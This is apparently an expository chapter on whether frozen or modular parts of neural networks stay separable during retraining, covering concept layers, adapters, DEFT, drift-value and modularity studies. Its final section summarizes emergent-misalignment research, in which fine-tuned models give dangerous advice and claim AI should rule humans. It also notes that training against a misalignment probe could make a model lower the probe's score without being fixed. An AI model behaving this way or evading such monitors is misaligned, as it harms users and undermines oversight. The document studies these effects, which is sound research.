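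One remedy is to round the scores to 0 or 1, and another is to train the reader on the true concept labels so that it never learns from the core's exact scores. Both can lower accuracy if the concept list leaves out something the task needs. Havasi and colleagues (2022) address this by predicting yes-or-no concepts one after another, so that each prediction can depend on the earlier ones, and by adding a separate channel for missing information. This channel makes the reader more accurate, but the information it carries is unlabeled, and engineers who replace the core have to reproduce that information too.

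### Concept layers in a trained model

Koh's models need a dataset with concept labels. Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, insert concepts into an existing language model without such labels. They run a description of each concept through the model's lower layers and scale the resulting vector to length 1. These vectors form the rows of a matrix M. For a text with representation a, the layer computes the concept scores Ma and turns them back into a representation for the upper layers:

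a′ = M⁺Ma

where M⁺ is the pseudoinverse of M, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. The upper layers then train to reproduce the original model's representations. The lower layers have to stay frozen, because changing them would change the meaning of the concept vectors.

Bidusa and Markovitch tested this on a small model that turns sentences into 384-dimensional vectors, using 100 concepts chosen from Wikipedia's categories. They also checked whether a classifier trained on the original model still worked after the change. The table shows the percentage accuracy in sorting news, Yelp reviews of products and businesses, and encyclopedia entries. "General" concepts came from ordinary text and "specific" ones from text for the task.

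| Core and classifier | News | Yelp reviews | Encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original core, original classifier | 91.63 | 90.78 | 98.25 |
| General concepts, retrained classifier | 91.78 | 90.44 | 98.39 |
| General concepts, original classifier | 90.91 | 87.66 | 98.06 |
| Specific concepts, retrained classifier | 91.86 | 90.84 | 98.32 |
| Specific concepts, original classifier | 90.92 | 89.50 | 98.09 |

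The old classifier lost little accuracy on two of the tasks but 3.1 points on the reviews. Its answers differed from the original system's on 8.5% of the reviews, more than the drop in accuracy suggests. A retrained classifier recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, so most of the loss came from a mismatch between the old classifier and the representations it read.

The concept names restrict the interface less than they appear to. Multiplying by M⁺M keeps the part of a representation that lies in the space spanned by the concept vectors and removes the rest. Any other 100 vectors that span the same space would give the same a′, whatever their names. The upper layers can therefore use any information in that space, including information unrelated to the named concepts, so the design does not prevent leakage. Bidusa and Markovitch do not report a comparison with 100 random directions, which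 would show how much the choice of concepts matters.

They do show that people can use the scores to change the model's behavior. When they weakened the "Economy" concept, the classifier's output changed from negative to positive for some reviews that complained about prices. They present only a few examples and call this a proof of concept.

### Apple's adapters

Apple runs a language model with about 3 billion weights on its phones and computers. The base model stays frozen, and the device loads a small, replaceable LoRA adapter for the task at hand, such as summarizing a message. Since 2025, developers have also been able to train adapters for their own apps.

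The interface holds only within one version of the base model. Apple states in its 2025 developer documentation that each adapter works with only one model version and that developers must train a new adapter for every new version. Training fits an adapter's BA to one weight matrix, W₀. If an update changed W₀ to W₁, the layer would compute with W₁ + BA, a combination that nobody has trained or tested.

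Some old adapters might still work after a small update, as Tsatsos's probes did. But an adapter has more ways to fail than a probe, because it changes the activations that later layers receive. Apple could try to train new base models to stay compatible with old adapters, as Shen and colleagues did with old classifiers, but these would include adapters that outside developers trained and Apple has never seen. Under the current rule, a developer whose users have two versions of the base model needs two adapters and must keep the training data to make the next one.

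## When does the separation fail?

An Apple adapter can fail when Apple updates the weights around it. A frozen part of a single network can fail in the same way, because the parts that feed it are still training. This differs from the failures in earlier sections, where a core lacked information that a reader needed, features overlapped, or concept scores carried information beyond the concepts they were named for.

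### Frozen neurons with changed inputs

Suppose a frozen neuron C computes 0.9 times neuron A's output plus 0.1 times neuron B's output. A is also frozen, but B is trainable. When A and B both output 1, C outputs 1. If training raises B's output to 6, C's output rises to 1.5, although its weights of 0.9 and 0.1 haven't changed.

Mobahi and Bartlett (2026), in *Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)*, show how much damage this can do. They trained image classifiers on 20 classes from CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned them to recognize digits in photographs of house numbers. The table shows percent accuracy on both tasks, averaged over 20 runs. Guessing would score 5% on the old task.

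| What was trained | New task | Old task |
|---|---|---|
| New head only | 36.1 | 63.1 |
| New head and batch normalization | 81.9 | 5.4 |
| All weights | 94.1 | 7.5 |
| All weights, with EWC | 93.9 | 6.7 |
| Less important neurons only, with connections cut (DEFT) | 89.8 | 52.1 |

Batch normalization standardizes each neuron's signal, then multiplies it by a trained number, γ, and adds another, β. In the second row, every convolutional weight stayed frozen, yet the network lost the old task completely. Aguilar (2026) repeated the experiment in *What Should We Freeze?*, and accuracy fell to 6.1% even with the old head and running averages restored. The damage therefore came from the new values of γ and β, which changed the inputs to the frozen weights.

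DEFT, the method in the last row, prevents this by cutting connections. It estimates how much each neuron contributes, freezes the most important ones, and zeroes every connection from a trainable neuron to a frozen one before training starts. Connections in the other direction stay, so the trainable neurons can still use the old features. In the example above, cutting the connection from B immediately lowers the frozen neuron's result from 1 to 0.9, but nothing B learns afterwards can change it. DEFT resembles a progressive network, except that the new task uses the old network's less important neurons instead of an added column.

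### Which neurons to protect

Cutting connections does some damage at the start, so the choice of frozen neurons matters. Aguilar compared ways of choosing them on VGG-8, a small convolutional network, with the same two tasks. Both DEFT and Aguilar's own rule start from a neuron's capacity, which measures the size of its contribution to the next layer:

cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ √(average of ψᵢ²)

Here ψᵢ is the neuron's activation and wᵢ holds its outgoing weights. Aguilar's score, called removal-value, is

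Φᵢ = N cᵢ / (E − cᵢ)

where N is the number of neurons in the layer and E is the sum of their capacities. In a layer with capacities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first neuron scores 4 × 4 / 6 = 2.67 and the last scores 4 × 1 / 9 = 0.44. Within a layer, the score gives the same ranking as capacity, but it also allows comparisons between layers. DEFT instead removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least important, and records the cost of each removal when it happens. Removal-value approximates the average cost over all possible orders of removal.

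The table shows accuracy on the old task in percent. Accuracy on the new task was between 80% and 82% in every case.

| How the frozen neurons were chosen | 40% frozen, paths open | 40% frozen, paths cut | 70% frozen, paths open | 70% frozen, paths cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.36 | 5.03 | 6.99 | 8.69 |
| DEFT | 6.21 | 13.88 | 5.08 | 52.11 |
| Removal-value | 6.67 | 18.54 | 5.58 | 57.33 |

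Freezing 70% of the neurons preserved almost nothing when the paths into them were left open, however carefully the neurons were chosen. Choosing them by removal-value did slightly worse than choosing at random. When the paths were cut, removal-value beat DEFT by 5.22 points, with a standard error of 0.51. Cutting the paths into randomly chosen neurons hardly helped, so protection requires both choosing the right neurons and cutting the paths into them.

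Training the whole network at a twentieth of the learning rate is simpler, and it preserved 32.56% accuracy on the old task, more than any version with 40% of neurons frozen. Aguilar did not train the networks with open paths at this lower rate, so they might do better than they do in the table.

The advantage over DEFT is also less certain on other tasks. On a second pair of tasks, which used different CIFAR classes, removal-value was still much better than random choice. But when Aguilar compared the methods at equal accuracy on the new task, its lead over DEFT was too small to rule out chance.

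### Why the paths stay open in a transformer

In a transformer, one can't simply cut the connections from trainable parts to frozen ones, because they all read from and write to the same residual stream. Setting one of a frozen neuron's input weights to zero would remove everything it receives from one number in the stream, including what the frozen blocks and the original embedding contributed. Removing every contribution from the trainable blocks this way would leave the neuron with almost no input.

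Aguilar fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a language model, with some of its MLP neurons frozen, then measured what had changed the frozen neurons' inputs. About 49% of the change came from attention, 27% from trainable MLP neurons, and 24% from the frozen neurons themselves. The frozen neurons' weights had not changed, but their outputs had, and later frozen neurons read those outputs.

Since the changes can't be blocked, Aguilar tries to keep them small by freezing the individual weights whose updates would disturb the output most. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx. If training adds δ to the weight in row i and column j, output yᵢ changes by δxⱼ. The drift-value of that weight is

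πᵢⱼ = rᵢ² × (average of xⱼ²)

where rᵢ measures how strongly a change in yᵢ affects what the block adds to the residual stream. A weight with an average squared input of 4 and an rᵢ² of 0.5 scores 2. One with an average squared input of 0.25 and an rᵢ² of 2 scores 0.5, so the first is frozen before the second. Computing the scores takes one pass over a few unlabeled texts, and no gradients.

Drift-value doesn't depend on a weight's current size, whereas WANDA's pruning score grows with the weight's absolute value. WANDA's rule makes sense for pruning because deleting a large weight changes the output more than deleting a small one. But adding 0.01 to a weight has the same effect whether the weight was 0.02 or 2. The derivation of drift-value assumes that all updates are about equally large and that their signs are independent, which is only roughly true of real training.

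To test the score, Aguilar taught Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts and measured how well it kept its older abilities. Retention is the model's lowest accuracy across three multiple-choice tests, where guessing scores about 0.25. In the last four rows, Aguilar froze all the attention weights and 35.2% of the weights in every MLP matrix. Each figure is an average over nine random seeds.

| What was frozen | Retention |
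|---|---|
| Original model, before fine-tuning | 0.577 |
| Nothing | 0.263 |
| Attention | 0.356 |
| Attention and random MLP weights | 0.426 |
| Attention and MLP weights chosen by WANDA's score | 0.458 |
| Attention and MLP weights chosen by drift-value | 0.502 |
| Attention and MLP weights chosen by Fisher score | 0.511 |

All the fine-tuned models learned about 99% of the facts. Full fine-tuning reduced at least one old ability to roughly the level of guessing, while freezing attention and the weights with the highest drift-values prevented about three quarters of that loss. Choosing which weights to freeze by drift-value worked clearly better than choosing them at random or by WANDA's score. The difference between drift-value and the Fisher score, a gradient-based measure of importance like the one in EWC, was within the margin of error.

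Freezing selected weights slows the damage but does not stop it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, retention fell from 0.642 to 0.524 after 40 passes through the facts and to 0.443 after 160, with the same weights frozen throughout. It is also unclear whether the drift-value method retains more than LoRA. On the same model, it retained 0.053 more when both methods stored the original network's weights in the same way, but 0.047 less when it used a different rounding method.

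### Adding to a frozen vision model

An experiment with a small version of DINOv3 shows the same problem in an image model. Aguilar trained it to recognize objects from point clouds, sets of points in three-dimensional space, and then retested it on photographs. Training was deliberately harsh, with a high learning rate, and full fine-tuning reduced image accuracy from 0.728 to 0.025. With DEFT, accuracy was 0.044 with the usual cuts between MLP neurons and 0.030 without them. The cuts helped so little because changes could still travel along the residual stream. Freezing attention and the weights with the highest drift-values kept accuracy at 0.440.

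Two other methods trained only new parts attached to the original network. Adding small adapters after each MLP left image accuracy at 0.373. Widening each MLP by 10% with new neurons left it at 0.725, almost the original level, and the model recognized point clouds about as well as with the other methods. Both additions write to the residual stream, so either could change the inputs to the frozen weights. The adapters changed the activations for photographs, but the new neurons apparently had little effect on them. An engineer who adds parts to a frozen network therefore still has to check how active those parts are on the old inputs.

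These experiments measure whether the whole network can still do the old task, and don't test whether an old probe still works. In VGG-8, a probe that reads only the protected neurons should keep working after the cuts if normalization also stays the same, but the transformer results don't guarantee this for transformers.

### Weights that serve one function

DEFT also assumes that a few important neurons can perform the old task. This assumption would hold most easily if a trained network were modular, with a separate set of neurons for each function. An engineer could then freeze one set and retrain another.

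Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for such divisions among individual weights. They froze a trained network and trained a mask that keeps or removes each weight. The mask is trained to preserve performance on one function, and a penalty favors removing all other weights. Each mask entry ends up as 0 or 1, because intermediate values would rescale the weights and could create abilities the network lacked. The remaining weights are enough to perform the function.

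In one experiment, networks learned to compute both a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. They learned addition separately for each sum instead of learning it once and reusing it. After the researchers removed all the weights needed for the first sum, a feedforward network got only 20% of the first sums right but 94% of the second. In a recurrent network, the figures were 2% and 100%.

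When two different functions used the same inputs and outputs, as with addition and multiplication, they shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are. They suggest that it is difficult for a network to route data from different places to the same weights without also changing its format.

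They found the same lack of reuse when a network learned a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different order. Only the first layer had to change, since it could put the pixels back in order for the layers above. But even when they gave the network a new first layer for every task, it used new weights in the later layers and shared old ones only when it ran out of free ones.

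Image classifiers also contained specialized weights. The researchers trained masks on CIFAR-10 with one class left out, but kept that class's connections in the output layer. Accuracy dropped sharply on the missing class but hardly changed on the others. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network tended to mistake airplanes for birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background.

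Specialized weights should make it easier to change one function without disturbing others, but Csordás and colleagues warn that the separation they found between addition and multiplication may not be enough to prevent interference. Updating a function is also harder when the network has duplicate copies of it, because retraining one copy can leave another unchanged.

### Functions that share neurons but not directions

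Two functions can use the same neurons and still be separable. If one uses the direction (0.8, 0.6) and the other uses (−0.6, 0.8), both neurons take part in both functions, but a rotation would give each function its own coordinate. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such hidden divisions. They learned a matrix Q that turns a representation h into three parts:

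Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

The first two parts should each contain what one function needs, and the third holds everything else. The researchers compared matrices that only reorder the neurons, matrices that rotate the representation, and invertible matrices that can also stretch and skew it.

To test a division in recurrent networks, researchers set z_A to zero, converted the result back with Q⁻¹ and let the network continue. They then did the same with z_B. Their index of separation is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the difference is negative. Suppose removing z_A lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on task A and 5 on task B, while removing z_B lowers it by 50 on task B and 10 on task A. The index is then 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

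The networks had learned 11 tasks modeled on neuroscience experiments. One was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. The table shows how well each kind of division separated these two tasks, for networks with each of two activation functions.

| Division | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
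| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Any invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, a rotation reveals a clear separation that is not visible in the individual neurons. A general linear map reveals a slightly sharper one.

A flexible map might create a division that the network doesn't have. To test this, Saha and colleagues ran two controls on ten networks that had learned to judge either the motion or the color of a stimulus, depending on a cue. The learned maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled motion and color targets. The separation therefore depends on structure in the network and not only on the flexibility of the map.

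The method also failed, as it should, when one task included the other, such as making the same comparison with or without a delay. The index never exceeded 0.052 in these cases, even with the most favorable settings. Functions that share part of their computation may not be cleanly separable in any coordinates.

In the motion and color networks, a probe predicted the strength of the motion well from a single direction (R² = 0.77), and a second probe did the same for color (0.76). Yet removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the larger subspaces did impair the tasks, so the networks evidently relied on more dimensions than these. A direction that works well for a probe may therefore be the wrong one to freeze.

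The evidence from larger models is weaker. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, a linear map separated an image's content from its artistic style. An image's nearest neighbors shared its style 16 times as often in the style part as in the content part. The ratio was 1.1 when the map could only reorder neurons, and it stayed close to 1 with shuffled labels. Small language models showed a similar separation between grammar and meaning. But both experiments only compared nearest neighbors, and neither removed one part to test what the model could no longer do. The results therefore show that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not that the models use them separately.

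The two studies are compatible because Csordás and colleagues examined weights and Saha and colleagues examined directions. Both found some that serve one function, even where the neurons involved serve several. Neither study retrained one function to see whether the other still worked.

A boundary between directions is also harder to protect than one between neurons, because activation functions work on one neuron at a time. Suppose function A uses the direction (1, 1) with strength 1, and function B uses (1, −1) with strength 0. The two neurons' activations are then (1, 1), and a ReLU leaves them unchanged. If training raises B's strength to 2, the activations become (3, −1), and the ReLU turns them into (3, 0). This has a strength of 1.5 along each direction, so A's strength has risen from 1 even though only B was trained. Keeping A's direction fixed in one layer is therefore not enough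 to protect A in the next.

### Layers that depend on one another

Even if the core stays fixed, retraining the parts that read it from scratch may not recover the original performance. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues showed this in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They trained an eight-layer network on half of the ImageNet classes, froze its lower layers, reset the upper layers to random weights, and trained those on the same classes again. Upper-layer weights that gave the original performance were known to exist, because the network had them before the reset, but retraining did not always find equally good ones.

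When Yosinski and colleagues froze the first one or two layers of a trained network and retrained the rest, the new network matched the original. It did worse when they froze the layers up to the middle of the network, especially up to the fourth or fifth layer. Performance recovered when they froze nearly all the layers, probably because there was less to relearn. They attribute the drop to co-adaptation, in which neighboring layers had developed features that depended on one another, and retraining the upper layers alone could not restore the combination. Letting the lower layers train as well removed the drop.

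Yosinski et al. (2014) split ImageNet's classes into two halves, froze the lower layers of a network trained on one half, and trained new upper layers on the other half. When they cut the network in the middle layers, accuracy fell partly because the cut separated layers that had adapted to each other during training. When they cut it near the top, accuracy fell mostly because the frozen features were too specific to the original classes. A low score after replacing a reader could therefore mean that the core is unsuitable for the task or that the cut is in a bad place.

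Later work suggests that cutting a network between layers often does less lasting damage than the 2014 results of Yosinski and colleagues imply. In stitching experiments by Lenc and Vedaldi and by Bansal and colleagues, one trained linear layer repaired much of the damage. Much of the apparent dependence between layers can therefore be a difference in format that a linear map corrects. But the upper layers in those experiments had already been trained, whereas Yosinski and colleagues had to train theirs from random weights, which is harder.

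In Aguilar's experiment with VGG-8, 40% of the neurons were frozen at random and their connections from the other neurons were removed. With nothing done to repair the loss, accuracy on the old task was 5.03%, the same as guessing. The frozen neurons had kept their weights and were protected from later changes, but they had lost too many of the inputs they needed.

Transformers tolerate cuts between layers better. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers from language models or swapped neighboring ones. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. A likely reason is that the residual stream carries the earlier layers' output past a missing layer. The residual stream also makes it difficult to isolate a frozen part of the network.

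### Distant behaviors that share a direction

Training on a narrow task can also change behavior that seems unrelated to it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and doesn't tell the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by giving dangerous advice or claiming that AI should rule over humans. On selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model.

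The researchers also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. Neither caused the broad change. The code in the second control was just as insecure, so the effect depends on what the examples imply about the assistant as well as on the code. The version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases for some models.

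One explanation is that the model already represents something like "harmful character" as a direction that the readers for many behaviors use. Suppose d is the unit vector in that direction, and fine-tuning adds 2d to the activations. If the reader for insecure code has a dot product of 0.8 with d, its score rises by 1.6. If the reader for hostile advice has a dot product of 0.6, its score rises by 1.2, and the training data contains no advice that would push it back down.

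Researchers have found directions that fit this account. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to compare GPT-4o before and after such training. Several features linked to misaligned characters had become more active, and one, which they call "toxic persona", had the strongest effect. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model's activations reduced them. Fine-tuning the misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behavior, which suggests the model's earlier abilities were still there.

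In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found a shared direction in another model family. They misaligned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with only nine rank-1 LoRA adapters, then extracted a misalignment direction from the activations of one fine-tuned model. Removing this direction also greatly reduced misalignment in models trained on different harmful data and with larger adapters. Six of the nine adapters contributed to general misalignment, while two mainly affected responses on the subject of the training data.

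Freezing the core's weights does not prevent this kind of failure, because it can happen with LoRA, which leaves every original weight frozen. A small addition is enough to cause it if it writes along a direction that many later parts already read. While the adapters are attached, their effects may extend beyond the task they were trained on.

If a reader's output enters the core's training objective, the core may change to produce the output that the objective rewards. For example, a probe for such a direction could warn developers about misalignment, but if they also trained the model to keep the probe's score low, the core might change in whatever way lowers the probe's score.
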